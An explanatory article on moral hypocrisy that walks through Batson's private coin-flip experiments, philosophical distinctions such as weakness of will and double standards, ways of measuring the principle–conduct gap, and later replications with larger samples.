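# Moral hypocrisy experiments and the gap between endorsed principles and conduct

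## What counts as a gap between principle and conduct

In social psychology, moral hypocrisy commonly means wanting to appear moral, to oneself or to others, while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. The psychologist Daniel Batson, who has studied it in experiments since the late 1990s, contrasts it with moral integrity, which means wanting to act on a moral principle for its own sake. Both are motives, which nobody can observe directly. An observer sees only a gap between principle and conduct, where someone endorses a principle such as fairness and then does something else. Hypocrisy is only one possible explanation of such a gap, and the choice of explanation affects what we infer about a person's values from their words and actions.

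Batson's coin-flip experiments put people in almost exactly the position of Marta, a hypothetical woman who has to divide two tasks between herself and a stranger. She has a pleasant task that earns a raffle ticket and a dull one that earns nothing, and the stranger will never learn who decided. Marta says a coin toss is the fair way to settle it, tosses a coin, loses, and takes the pleasant task anyway. Afterwards she thinks she behaved decently enough.

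### Ways to describe what Marta did

Suppose Marta never meant to do the dull task. She wanted the ticket and she wanted to look fair, and flipping a coin let her have both, since she could keep a good result and ignore a bad one. *Moral masquerades* (Batson, 2008) describes this as moral hypocrisy. With no audience, Marta has to convince herself, and Batson argues that nobody can fully reach the hypocrite's goal without self-deception.

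The philosopher Joshua May doubts that the motive is as self-interested as it sounds. In *Getting Less Cynical about Virtue* (2017), he argues that Marta has to represent her act as moral to appear moral to herself, and that it is hard to see why she would bother unless she already cared about being moral. Similarly, he argues that a person who only wants to escape punishment has reason to feel fear, but that guilt presupposes some concern for the rule. So on May's view, a private rationaliser has some integrity, mixed with self-interest. He could be right, but Marta might also just enjoy thinking well of herself, and she may not be able to tell which motive she has.

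The same act could also be explained by weakness of will, which means acting against a principle one sincerely holds because the temptation or the sacrifice required is too great. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out the standard definition, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the agent acts intentionally, believes that an alternative is open to her, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Marta fits if she tosses the coin in good faith, sees that she has lost, thinks she ought to take the dull task, and chooses the pleasant one. She doesn't have to be overwhelmed by temptation. J. L. Austin's example was a diner at a college high table who calmly helps himself to two portions of ice cream, perhaps against his principles.

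In *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?*, Batson and Thompson (2001) call a close relative of this "overpowered integrity", in which a person sets out to be moral but abandons the goal once it becomes clear how much they would lose by it. Whether Marta's case is overpowered integrity or hypocrisy depends on what she intended while the coin was still in the air.

Davidson's definition also has trouble with people who change their minds just before acting. Suppose Marta loses the coin toss and promptly decides that a single toss was a silly way to settle things. When she takes the pleasant task, she thinks it is the best thing to do, so she is not acting against her judgment. Richard Holton would still call her weak-willed, because he defines weakness of will as abandoning a resolution, an intention that a person forms in order to resist an inclination she expects to feel. Alison McIntyre points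 out that if only action against one's current judgment counts as irrational, a person can escape the charge by talking herself out of the judgment. McIntyre thinks someone who knowingly acts against her judgment is usually less irrational than someone who does this.

A double standard means judging the same act more leniently in oneself than in others. Suppose Tom, in the next room, also loses his toss and takes the pleasant task anyway. Marta calls that cheating but considers her own choice understandable because she had had a long day. Some such distinctions are legitimate, and Shea's *Hypocrisy as Two-Faced* proposes a test for the spurious ones. The test is whether Marta would excuse Tom if she learned that he had had a long day too, or would look for some other difference.

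Hypocritical blame means blaming others for an act that one has chosen, or would choose, oneself. It often goes with a double standard but does not need one. Marta might think herself just as guilty as Tom, keep quiet about her own toss, and still blame him. Shea calls this behavioural hypocrisy because Marta avoids other people's blame, whereas an attitudinal hypocrite avoids believing that she deserves any. The blamer need not have done the act herself. Rossi (2021), in *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, gives the case of Wanda, whose cousin has looked up a man's medical file because she wanted to date him. Wanda knows that she would have done the same, but calls her cousin a terrible person.

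Finally, Marta may not hold the principle, or not in the way her words suggest. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people sometimes use "ought" in an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinion counts, would say one ought. Marta's "fair" could work like that. Hare also made the much stronger claim that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something, and is able to do it, does it. If he is right, weakness of will is impossible, and Marta either could not help herself or never believed in the toss. Few people who have put off work they thought they should be doing will accept this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry does not accept it either. Some people do profess principles they don't hold, but failing to act on a principle is not enough to prove this.

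Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes a subtler way of not quite holding a principle, which is to treat it as an ideal rather than a requirement. If two people kneel to help with spilled groceries and see an expensive-looking bracelet at the same instant, each seems to deserve an equal chance at it. If one of them got there earlier and saw it alone, offering to toss a coin for it would be kind, but few people would think she owed the other person that offer. Marta is rather like the early arrival, because the stranger is out of sight and she happens to be the one who decides. When she calls the toss fair, she may mean that tossing would be admirable, not that skipping it would be wrong. On this reading, she fell short of an ideal without breaking a principle "in the strict sense". The argument fits people who never toss the coin better than it fits Marta, who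 did toss it and would presumably have called a win fair.

Some of these descriptions can fit the same person. A double standard is a pattern in someone's judgments, while hypocrisy and weakness of will are claims about why she acted, so Marta could be weak-willed on Monday and hard on Tom on Tuesday. *When Values and Behavior Conflict* (Graham, Meindl and colleagues, 2015) sorts psychologists' definitions of moral hypocrisy into duplicity, double standards and weakness, and includes conflicts between values and behaviour that involve no public claim. Rossi is stricter, arguing that neither weakness of will nor a change of mind is hypocritical in itself and that the inconsistency has to come from a vice such as complacency or self-righteousness. He would not call Marta a hypocrite if she felt ashamed and handed over the ticket, but he might if she shrugged. Batson's narrower usage has a practical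 advantage for experimenters, because it ties the word to one motive that they can try to isolate.

### Two ways of measuring the gap

Psychologists have mostly measured hypocrisy in two ways, and *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* (Yu, Siegel and Crockett, 2018) describes both. The first compares a person's judgment with her own decision, as when she judges an act wrong but does it. The second compares her judgment of herself with her judgment of someone else who did the same thing.

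Yu and colleagues also show how to put both on a numerical scale. In their set-up a person chooses between more money for herself with more painful electric shocks for a stranger, and less money with fewer shocks. They write the value of the more harmful option as

V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) the person's aversion to harming others, from 0 for someone who looks only at the money to 1 for someone who looks only at the shocks. When V is zero the person is indifferent, and the model gives even odds of either choice. That happens when the extra money per extra shock equals κ/(1 − κ). With a κ of 0.7 she needs about 2.3 units of money for each shock; with a κ of 0.3, about 0.4 is enough.

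The researcher can also ask the same person to judge such choices. If her judgments imply the higher price and her own choices the lower one, the judgment-against-decision measure of her hypocrisy is the difference between the two indifference points. For the self-against-other measure, the researcher compares the point at which she starts to condemn her own choices with the point at which she starts to condemn other people's.

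The measures can disagree about the same person. If Marta condemns herself and Tom equally, she shows no double standard, yet her decision completely contradicts her judgment. Someone who has never faced the choice can show a double standard when asked to imagine it, but there is no conduct to compare with her judgment. Neither measure identifies a motive. Marta's judgment conflicts with her decision in the same way whether she planned to ignore the coin or lost her nerve, and if she called the toss "fair" only in Sie's looser sense, a carelessly worded questionnaire will record a conflict that does not exist. A double standard can also arise without any wish to look good. In the model that Yu and colleagues use, profit partly excuses harm, so a person who gives her own gains more weight than other people's will blame herself less.

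Coin-toss studies also need an override rate, which is the share of people who take the better task after losing the toss. Only the losers count in the denominator. If 100 people toss a fair coin and 75 end up with the better task, about 50 lost the toss and, assuming the winners kept the better task, about 25 of those losers overrode the result. The override rate is therefore about one half, although only a quarter of everyone who tossed the coin overrode the result.

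### What an observer could learn from Marta

Suppose someone has to divide tasks for Marta tomorrow and wants to do it as she would want. They are in the position of a value learner, a person or software system that estimates what people value from their words and behaviour in order to act on it.

The observers in one of the tasks that Yu and colleagues describe do something close to this. They watch another person trade money against shocks and predict each choice before seeing it. In the model of how they learn, an observer starts with an estimate of the other person's κ and some uncertainty about it. After each choice, the observer adjusts the estimate by an amount that depends on how wrong the prediction was, multiplied by the uncertainty, so a surprise changes the estimate more when the observer knows little. But the observers only predict, and do not have to act for anyone. They also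 see only choices, and the model has no term for what the other person says about right and wrong, which is half the evidence in Marta's case.

A stated principle is what a person says is right, fair or best. Marta's stated principle is that a coin should decide.

Marta's choice shows a revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices suggest they want. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), someone ranks an option at least as high as another if she picks it when she could have had the other. Marta therefore ranks the pleasant task at least as high as the dull one. But she could have taken the pleasant task without tossing a coin, so her choice to toss suggests some wish to go through the motions of fairness.

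An idealised preference is what a person would want if better informed and after careful reflection. In the philosopher Richard Arneson's version, the person has all the relevant information, deliberates thoroughly in a calm mood, and makes no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences says there seems to be no easy way to work out idealised preferences from a person's current ones.

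### Three meanings of a "real" commitment

People who hear Marta's story tend to ask whether she was really committed to fairness. The question can mean at least three things.

Asking whether Marta really holds a principle can mean asking whether it predicts what she does. Hare's view comes close to making this the only meaning. The philosopher of economics Don Ross defends a milder version, in which revealed preferences count as real when they help explain and predict behaviour better than anything else does. By this standard Marta's belief in the toss looks weak but not absent, since she did pick up the coin.

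The question can also be whether Marta's commitment would survive her own reflection. Rossi defines a commitment as an evaluative judgment plus at least some motivation to act on it, so Marta can have one even on a day when other motives are stronger. Other philosophers also require that the person would endorse the judgment under good conditions for reflection. Such reflection may not support what Marta says now. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, a doctoral student who keeps concluding that she should finish her chemistry degree and keeps discounting her own restlessness and sadness, although she has excellent reasons to leave.

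The question can also be about authority, or whether other people should act on this commitment when they act on Marta's behalf. Facts about her psychology alone do not settle that. Her wish for fairness concerns the stranger's good as well as her own, so a person who acts on it is not simply serving her welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of welfare that paternalism becomes hard to avoid if someone else decides which of a person's wishes count.

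The differences between the three meanings matter when a colleague has to fill in tomorrow's task sheet for Marta. "Take the pleasant task when nobody will know" may predict her conduct very well, though she would disown it on calm reflection. Suppose she also concludes that a decent person gives strangers the better task. That commitment survives reflection but predicts nothing she does. Unless she had asked for it, the colleague would still be overstepping by assigning her the dull task because of that commitment.

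Suppose instead that Marta and the stranger agreed beforehand to a toss, that she lost, and that on reflection she decided the agreement was foolish and no longer binds her. The rule doesn't predict her behaviour, and she rejects it on reflection, but the colleague still has good reason to honour the result because the stranger has a claim to it. Which commitment should win in such cases is a separate question, and the colleague can't answer it by studying Marta more closely. Watching more tosses and asking Marta again next week would show the colleague what Marta does and thinks, but to learn whether the stranger has a claim, she would have to find out what the two of them agreed.

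## Batson's coin-flip experiments

Batson gave Marta's choice to university students. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reported the first three studies, which he and four colleagues conducted with 80 female undergraduates. Papers in 1999 and 2002 mostly examined how people who ignore a coin toss manage to think well of themselves afterwards. The groups were small, and some of the best-known percentages come from ten people.

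### The procedure

A student thought she was taking part in a study of how rewards affect people's performance and feelings. She read that she and another participant, whom she would never meet, would each do one of two tasks. One task earned raffle tickets towards a $30 prize. The other earned nothing, and the instructions described it as dull and boring.

She was then told that a random draw had given her the job of assigning the tasks, and that her partner would not know anyone had made a choice. In fact there was no partner, and every student got the job. The experimenter left her alone behind a closed door to mark on a slip of paper who would do which task.

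In the versions with a coin, the participant also read a short statement that most people think an even-handed method such as flipping a coin is the fairest way to assign the tasks, but that the decision was hers. This description comes from *Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016), a master's thesis for which Defever consulted Batson and reused his materials. According to Sie, the coin came in a sealed plastic wrapper, and the participant could choose whether to use it.

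Afterwards, on a questionnaire, she stated what the most moral way to assign the tasks would have been. She also rated whether the way she had made the assignment was morally right, from 1 ("not at all") to 9 ("yes, totally").

Privacy takes away the usual reason for looking fair, which is that somebody might be watching. It also hides the toss from the experimenters, so in the basic version they cannot say of any one student that she cheated. They can only estimate the override rate, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier example of 100 tosses. If a share s of the people who toss the coin end up with the better task, and every winner keeps it, the override rate r is

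r = 2s − 1

### The 1997 studies

Study 1 had no coin and no statement about fairness. Of 20 students, 16 gave themselves the better task, and only one said afterwards that this was moral. Sie gives the mean self-rating of those who took the better task as 4.4, and of those who gave it away as 8.4. (Four people gave it away, and four whole-number ratings cannot average 8.4, so the second figure may be a slip or may draw on more than one study.)

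Most of these students did something they did not rate as very moral, although nobody had told them what morality required. This is a gap between principle and conduct, but it is not yet hypocrisy in Batson's sense, because a person who takes the better task and admits that it wasn't the moral thing to do is being fairly open about their selfishness.

Study 2 introduced the coin. Ten of the 20 students tossed it, and nine of those ten took the better task. If all ten had obeyed a fair coin, nine or more would have won the better task only about once in a hundred tries. With s at 0.9, the estimated override rate is 0.8, or about four of the five expected losers. The actual number of losers could easily have been three or seven. Assuming that the one student who gave the better task away had lost her toss, two of the three losers or six of the seven would have overridden the coin. The estimate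 is rough, but the actual override rate would be low only if nearly everyone had won the toss.

According to Sie's figures, nine of the ten students who did not toss the coin also took the better task, so the toss would have made no difference to a real partner. But students who took the better task after tossing rated the morality of their decision at 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without tossing. Both means are possible averages of nine whole-number ratings (64/9 and 32/9), which is consistent with nine students in each group having taken the better task.

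Nine of the 20 students in Batson's study took the better task without opening the coin's wrapper, and they rated their own conduct poorly. Two students gave the better task away. The other nine tossed the coin and took the better task, of whom perhaps five had won the toss and four had cheated. The students who took the task openly therefore outnumbered the cheats by about two to one. Batson's hypocrites were only about a fifth of the group, but they were a large majority of those who tossed and lost.

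In Study 3, an assignment by the experimenter replaced the coin, and each of the remaining 40 students could accept it or decide for herself. Students accepted significantly more often when it gave them the better task. Someone who thought it fair to let another person decide would have accepted either task, so at least some students were using the procedure selectively. But this is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the coin flips, because a student who rejects the dull task and takes the better one does little to appear fair. Any hypocrisy lay with students who accepted a favourable assignment but would have refused an unfavourable one, and the study could not identify them because each student received only one assignment.

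In a variation on the coin study, the experimenters told participants that their partner would hear how they had made the decision. Sie reports that about 80% then tossed the coin, up from half, but participants assigned the tasks no more fairly than before.

The researchers also measured how much personal responsibility people said they took for acting morally. Batson found no sign that high scorers were the ones who accepted the coin flip's result when they lost, as would be expected if the scores reflected moral integrity. He concluded that people who reported more responsibility showed more hypocrisy, not more integrity.

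### How people fooled themselves

A student who loses the coin toss may take the better task anyway and still think she behaved well, even though she has just read that a coin toss is fair. In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways she might maintain this view of her behavior.

A participant might misperceive what she did. The coin comes up heads, and she decides that heads must have meant her. This is easy with an ordinary coin and no witness, particularly if she never clearly settled beforehand which side was whose. Alternatively, she might see accurately what she did but avoid comparing it with her standard of fairness.

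A person can misperceive her conduct as fair, or avoid comparing it with her moral standards, without believing two contradictory things at once. Batson borrows the philosopher Alfred Mele's idea of "ordinary self-deception", in which a wish influences how a person handles the evidence. He thinks misperception would be the better strategy for anyone who could manage it, because a person who is convinced that she acted fairly can examine her conduct closely without changing her mind. Avoiding the comparison is less secure, since anything that draws her attention to the mismatch can defeat it. The two strategies therefore require different tests.

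To test for misperception, the researchers labelled the coin. One side gave the better task to the participant and the other gave it to her partner, so the result of a toss was clear. If people had been cheating by misreading the coin, the labels should have made the results fairer, but participants who tossed it still took the better task far too often for a fair toss. Sie describes the results as unchanged.

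That counts against the simplest kind of misreading, but even with a labeled coin, someone can decide that the first toss was only practice and toss again until she wins. She knows what the coin showed each time, but she can still tell herself that a coin decided. Defever later filmed participants in his own version and looked for repeated tosses, among other things.

To test for avoidance, Batson's team placed a mirror in the room where participants made their decision. Earlier experiments had suggested that people who see their own reflection become more aware of how their behaviour compares with their standards. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologists Edward Diener and Marc Wallbom, students made self-aware in this way cheated less on a test. To make the mirror less suspicious, Batson's team attached a sign saying that it belonged to another study and asking people not to touch it.

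With the mirror facing them, exactly half of the people who tossed the coin took the better task. They rated the morality of their decision at 8.80 on average, near the top of the scale. Even among those who did not toss, 62% took the better task, well below the 90% in 1997. Defever notes that this was the only condition in all of Batson's studies where the hypocrisy pattern disappeared, and that in the others 85 to 90% of those who tossed took the better task.

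The mirror result is probably the most quoted finding of the series, but it comes from very few people. According to Defever, 23 participants in that study tossed the coin, only ten of them in front of the mirror. Five of those ten took the better task for themselves, which makes it unlikely that the mirror had no effect. If the true share had been 85%, five or fewer out of ten would have taken it only about 1% of the time.

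Five of ten is consistent with complete honesty in front of the mirror, but also with a fair amount of cheating. If participants still overrode 40% of the tosses they lost, 70% would be expected to take the better task, and a sample of ten would contain five or fewer who did so about 15% of the time.

Batson's team thought the mirror made participants compare their conduct with a standard. Defever suggests that seeing their own face might instead have felt like being watched, which would make them more worried about getting caught. His own study, which was larger, found no effect of mirrors.

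### When nobody had named a standard

In the mirror study, participants read the statement about fairness before they decided. The third study of 1999 tested the mirror's effect without making a moral standard prominent beforehand. If self-awareness simply makes people behave better, it should do so here too, at least among those who think of fairness on their own.

Batson and colleagues found that self-awareness now brought people's standards closer to their behaviour, rather than bringing their behaviour closer to their standards as it had before, and they acted less morally. Some participants now said that the most moral way to assign the tasks was to give oneself the better one.

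Sie breaks down the answers of the participants who had the mirror but no stated standard. Four thought it most moral to give themselves the better task, five saw no morally right way to divide the tasks, three favoured some kind of random draw, and three would have given the better task to the other person. She gives the group size as 14, but these answers add up to 15, so either one of the numbers is wrong or somebody gave two answers.

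The discrepancy hardly affects the overall pattern. If one of the four is the error, three of 14 people, or about a fifth, named a standard that favoured themselves; if all four belong there, the share is a little over a quarter. The more common answer, that no way of dividing the tasks was morally right, removes the conflict equally well because it leaves no standard to break. But with so few people, two or three changed answers would make the pattern look quite different.

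Some of these participants may have been sincere, if Sie is right that people treat an equal chance as an ideal rather than a requirement. The students in the other studies may then have endorsed the coin because the instructions had just recommended it. The shift in standards still needs explaining, though, because the students in Study 1 in 1997 were not given a standard either, and only one of them called taking the better task moral. The obvious difference is the mirror, although this comparison is between two separate studies.

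### Cheats and honest winners

The 1997 data could not exclude an innocent explanation for the high self-ratings of people who tossed the coin. Some of them had won a fair toss and had every right to feel good about it, and the average combined their ratings with those of people who had cheated.

One more honest win among the nine students in 1997 who tossed the coin and took the better task would make the cheats look as self-critical as the students who took it openly without tossing. The nine gave themselves 64 points in total. If five won the toss honestly and rated themselves 9, the other four averaged 4.75, which is still higher than the 3.56 of the students who never tossed. If six won honestly and rated themselves 9, the other three averaged only 3.33.

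The same difficulty affects the scores for personal responsibility. A conscientious student who tosses the coin honestly has an even chance of getting the better task, and if she does, her outcome is the same as a selfish student's. A questionnaire could therefore identify honest people quite well and still predict poorly who gives the better task away.

In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) dealt with both problems by secretly watching the tosses. An observer outside the room looked through a tiny opening in the paper covering a small window, and coloured labels on the coin showed which side had come up. The researchers could then separate people who had won the toss from people who had lost and taken the better task anyway.

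People who tossed a coin and ignored the result rated the morality of their decision at 5.56 on average, significantly higher than the 3.89 average among those who took the better task without tossing. Batson and colleagues also found no evidence that honest winners explained why the responsibility scores failed to predict moral action.

Honest winners probably did inflate the original figures, however. In 1997, people who tossed the coin rated themselves about 3.6 points higher than people who did not. In 2002, the cheats rated themselves about 1.7 points higher than people who did not toss. The studies had different participants, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that honest winners accounted for a good part of the 1997 gap. In Defever's later version, honest winners rated themselves at 7.71, well above the cheats.

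A mean of 5.56 is just above the middle of a nine-point scale, so the cheats did not regard themselves as especially fair. The wording of the question may also have raised their ratings a little, since it asked about *the way* they had made the assignment. A person who tossed the coin and then overrode it might feel she deserved some credit for tossing it, even if she knew that overriding it was wrong. In that case she rated herself leniently, but she need not have deceived herself about what happened.

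The other study in the 2002 paper tested whether people falsified the toss because they were not thinking enough about social standards. The researchers found no support for that either. Had they found it, the behavior could have been put down to inattention rather than hypocrisy, since a student may simply lose track of what others would think fair.

### From the results to a motive

When moral people act immorally, psychologists usually blame poor moral judgment or pressure from the situation. Batson's *What's Wrong with Morality?* (2011) proposes that the cause is often their motive instead. He argues for this from the coin experiments largely by ruling out other explanations.

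Poor judgment is the easiest explanation to rule out, mainly because of Study 1. Few of the students in that study, whether they took the better task or gave it away, thought that taking it was moral. They might have realized this only when they answered the questionnaire, but students in Study 2 saw the fairness statement before they chose, and the override rate was still high. Situational pressure is harder to rule out completely. Nobody ordered the students to be selfish, and they weren't surrounded by people acting selfishly, but the raffle was a temptation, and a critic could reasonably count that as part of the situation.

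If the explanation is a motive, plain self-interest accounts well for the nine students in Study 2 who took the better task and left the coin in its wrapper, but not for the ten who tossed it. In a private room, a purely selfish person gains nothing by tossing a coin whose result she can ignore, unless she cares how the decision looks, if only to herself. The inference that some concern with morality is also involved therefore depends on the number of people who tossed, and the higher self-ratings of the cheats in 2002 suggest what they gained by tossing.

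Moral integrity would also explain why people toss the coin, but it cannot explain the result. People who want to be fair for fairness's sake should end up with the better task about half the time, but nine of the ten who tossed in Study 2 kept it. Winning the toss is no evidence of integrity, so the roughly five people who probably won cannot be assumed to be honest. The coin picks winners at random, which makes the losers a fair sample of everyone who tossed. If about four in five losers overrode the coin, about the same proportion of winners would presumably have done so had they lost, though with so few losers that figure is very uncertain.

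The remaining explanation is the motive Batson calls moral hypocrisy. In *Doing Business After the Fall*, Batson, Collins and Powell (2006) describe the pattern as people accepting the flip only if it favours themselves. They suggest that this motive might be useful, at least in business, because someone who appears moral can win other people's trust and still pursue her own gain. To explain why she would also try to look fair in private, Batson draws on the biologist Robert Trivers and the economist Robert Frank, who both wrote about how people come to trust each other. People are good at detecting deception, so a person who has deceived herself may find it easier to deceive others.

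The override rate shows what people did after losing the toss, and because the coin was random, we can infer that the winners would have done much the same had they lost. But it does not show what anyone intended when they tossed the coin, which leaves a gap in the argument. Students who tossed in good faith and gave in when they saw the result would produce the same nine out of ten. Batson accepts that this happens, and *Why Don't Moral People Act Morally?* reports evidence of both overpowered integrity and hypocrisy.

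The self-ratings are weak evidence that the cheats were not weak-willed in Davidson's sense. A weak-willed person still believes that she ought to have taken the dull task, so she would be expected to rate herself lower for it, perhaps as severely as the open takers did. The cheats in 2002 rated themselves more leniently than this. But they gave their ratings afterwards, when a person who had meant to be fair would have had time to find an excuse.

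Batson argues that people facing a mirror cannot avoid comparing their conduct with their standard, so they have to be fair in order to look fair to themselves. May takes the same result as a sign of integrity, because he doubts that people would behave more fairly on noticing that they are falling short if they did not care about fairness for its own sake. Both readings predict fairer tosses in front of the mirror, so the result cannot decide between them. It is evidence against plain selfishness, however, because someone who has no concern at all with fairness should not mind being reminded of it.

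The two readings lead to different predictions when the mirror is there but nobody has stated a standard. A person with integrity who becomes more self-aware should think harder about what is fair and then try to do it. A person who only wants her conduct and her standards to match can adjust either one, and she gives up nothing by adjusting the standard. Participants in the third study of 1999 moved towards adjusting the standard. This is the best evidence in the series for Batson's motive over May's, but it depends on 14 people, or possibly 15.

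## Repeats of the coin flip and rival explanations

Of the ten students who tossed Batson's coin in 1997, nine took the better task. Later researchers have given much the same choice to hundreds of people. In most of their studies, people who tossed the coin still got the better task more often than chance would predict, but by a smaller margin. Some of these researchers doubt that the people who tossed the coin were hypocrites.

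### The override rate in larger samples

The earlier formula, r = 2s − 1, estimates the override rate r from the share s of tossers who end up with the better task, so any error in s is doubled in r. For Batson's ten tossers r came out at 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval for s (roughly, the range of true shares that the data do not rule out) runs from 0.56 to almost 1. So r could lie anywhere between about 0.1 and almost 1, meaning that anywhere from one loser in ten to nearly all of them would cheat.

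Defever repeated the experiment at Michigan State University with a labelled coin. He excluded 37 students who had failed a check, run into equipment problems or skipped questions, which left 161. Half of them tossed the coin, as in 1997, but only 57 of the 81 tossers (70%) took the better task, which gives an override rate of 0.41.

He also had video, and colour coding on the coin let him read the result of each toss. Sixteen students lost and took the better task anyway. Since 24 tossers gave the better task away, there were at most 40 losers, so at least 40% of the losers cheated. The average rating tossers gave the morality of their decision was 7.05, with losers averaging 6.46 and winners 7.55, which implies about 37 losers and 44 winners. So 16 of about 37 losers, or 43%, cheated. The formula's estimate was very close to this, even though it assumes that no winners give the better task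 away and about three must have done so.

That leaves about 21 students who lost a private toss and accepted the dull task. Batson wrote in 2008 that he and his colleagues had found little evidence of moral integrity, but these students seem to be evidence of it, although a few may just have been afraid of getting caught. The cheats were only a tenth of all the students in the study, and nearly four times as many, 63, took the better task without flipping the coin.

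Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, moved the choice online in three studies with 1,151 American participants. The two tasks were sets of mental arithmetic, one lasting 5 minutes and the other 20. Participants could take the short task, take the long one or leave it to chance. In Studies 1 and 3, those who left it to chance tossed their own coin and reported the result, and about 68% and 69% of them took the short task. The override rates were 0.37 and 0.39. The paper's own cheating figure for Study 1 is lower, at 18.3%, because it is a share of everyone who tossed, and only about half of those people had lost.

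In Study 2, the researchers replaced the coin with a computerised randomiser rigged to give everyone the long task, so they could count the cheats directly. Of 233 people, 205 (88%) started the short task. Because nobody was assigned the short task, 88% is already the override rate, and applying the formula would wrongly lower it to 76%.

| Study | People who left it to chance | Took the better task | Override rate | 95% interval |
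|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 0.80 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Defever | 81 | 57 (70%) | 0.41 (0.43 from video) | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 1 | 101 | 69 (68%) | 0.37 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 3 | 242 | 168 (69%) | 0.39 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Dong and colleagues, Study 2 | 233 | 205 (88%) | 0.88 (everyone lost) | 0.8 to 0.9 |

It is unclear why so many more people cheated with the computer randomiser than with a coin. Dong and colleagues worried that participants would feel less anonymous with the randomiser, but that should have made them more honest. The instructions may have mattered, because they explained that participants would have to start the assigned task themselves, so that everyone would notice that they could start the other one instead. More people also chose the randomiser (about 72%) than the coin (46% and 40%), and far fewer took the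 short task openly. Clicking a button is less trouble than finding a coin, so the randomiser probably drew in people who would otherwise have just taken the short task. Some participants may also have suspected, correctly, that the computer wasn't random.

With an actual coin, these studies put the override rate at around 0.4, half of Batson's estimate but well inside his interval. Participants' sex may explain part of the difference. Batson's 1997 participants were all women, and in Defever's sample the odds of taking the better task were about two and a half times as high for women as for men. The basic finding is still secure, because if all 81 of Defever's participants who tossed the coin had been honest, 57 or more would have taken the better task only about once in several thousand repeats of the experiment.

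The mirror effect has replicated less well. Defever had one group of students face the backs of his mirrors, had a second face a single large mirror carrying a sign like Batson's, and surrounded a third with an array of mirrors. Among the students who tossed the coin, 68%, 73% and 70% respectively took the better task. Defever had expected mirrors to make people toss more often, but 51% of those with no mirror tossed, compared with 65% of those with one mirror and 36% of those surrounded by mirrors. Neither mirror group differed significantly from the group with no mirror.

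In his single-mirror group, 33 people tossed the coin, compared with ten in front of Batson's mirror. Batson's result could have been luck. The larger study is the better guide, and it shows no sign of an effect. Batson and May disagree about why a mirror makes people fairer, but it may not have that effect.

### Would people accept a toss they could not ignore?

Researchers can test what people intend when they pick up the coin by offering a toss that nobody can overrule. If Marta only wants to look fair, she should not want that toss, since she would lose the raffle ticket half the time. If she is sincere when she tosses, she should be willing to accept it, even if she might later overrule an ordinary coin.

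Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014), in *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?*, used a coin flip in a dictator game, in which one person decides how to allocate money and the other has no say. The figures here come from a 2013 Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract. In the first study, 26 of 64 dictators chose to toss a coin, and all 26 ended up with the result that favoured themselves. With honest tosses, the chance of that is about 1 in 67 million. In the third study, the dictators could not rig the coin, and only four of 32 chose it.

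This is the best evidence for a motive to appear moral, but it also counts against Batson's claim that hypocrites deceive themselves. A dictator who had deceived herself about her intentions would believe she was ready to accept the coin's result, so she would have no reason to avoid an honest flip. Lönnqvist and his co-authors conclude that their hypocrites knew what they were doing and wanted to impress other people. They also found that hypocrisy was associated with valuing conformity, and integrity with valuing universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare. However, their test does not rule out later self-deception, in which someone who has cheated avoids comparing what she did with her standards.

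If people who toss the coin in private are trying to impress someone, it is most likely the experimenters. The experimenters cannot see the coin, but they find out who got which task, and in the online studies they also see who asked for a toss. Dong and colleagues treat that request as a public act, because online workers need good approval ratings to get more work. An earlier conference version of the dictator paper includes a fourth study, in which hypocrisy became less common when people were more aware of how common it was. This fits the idea that people toss to impress others, since a toss would not impress someone who knows that people who toss rarely lose.

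Dong and colleagues also tested the effect of flattery by telling some participants that a personality test had placed them morally above about nine in ten people, and telling others that they were about average. In Study 3, 51% of the flattered group made a choice that looked fair, either the long task or the coin, compared with 43% of the others. Flattered participants who tossed the coin were no more honest afterwards. These results are what we would expect if people mainly want to appear moral, because flattery gives them an image to live up to and only the first choice is visible to others.

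The finding about honesty is weaker than it seems because half of the tossers presumably won. Including them in the results obscures differences among the losers, the same problem that honest winners caused for Batson's scores for personal responsibility. In Study 2, everyone lost, and participants who said that being moral was central to who they were did cheat less. Dong and colleagues suspect that these people felt less anonymous with the randomiser, but Study 2 may have been the only one of the three studies that could detect the difference.

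In a 2021 paper, Stephanie Lin and Dale Miller offered people a binding coin toss, and their result differed greatly from the dictator study's. INSEAD Knowledge's *We All Want to Be Good*, in which Lin describes the work, reports that they reminded 804 people that a coin toss is considered the fairest method and told them the result would be final. A task with a possible $10 bonus was at stake, yet 495 people (62%) left the decision to an automated randomiser.

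Chance cannot explain the gap between 62% and four in 32. The reminder about fairness may have contributed to it, and so may the type of game. Dictator games usually let people split the money evenly, so a fair-minded person has little need for a coin. But if people flip the coin only to appear fair, it is hard to see why 495 of them would give up the power to ignore the result.

In another of their studies, Lin and Miller let participants ignore the randomiser's result, and 54% used it, slightly fewer than the 62% who chose a binding toss. If the cheats were all people who would refuse a binding toss, the figure should have been well above 62%, because a non-binding toss would have attracted them as well as the sincere tossers. The two procedures differed, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a large group who toss only because they can cheat.

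Batson had seen something similar in an unpublished experiment that Sie describes. Participants who wanted a coin toss could make it themselves or have the experimenter make it, and the result of the experimenter's toss would be much harder to ignore. Of these participants, 80% chose to have the experimenter toss the coin.

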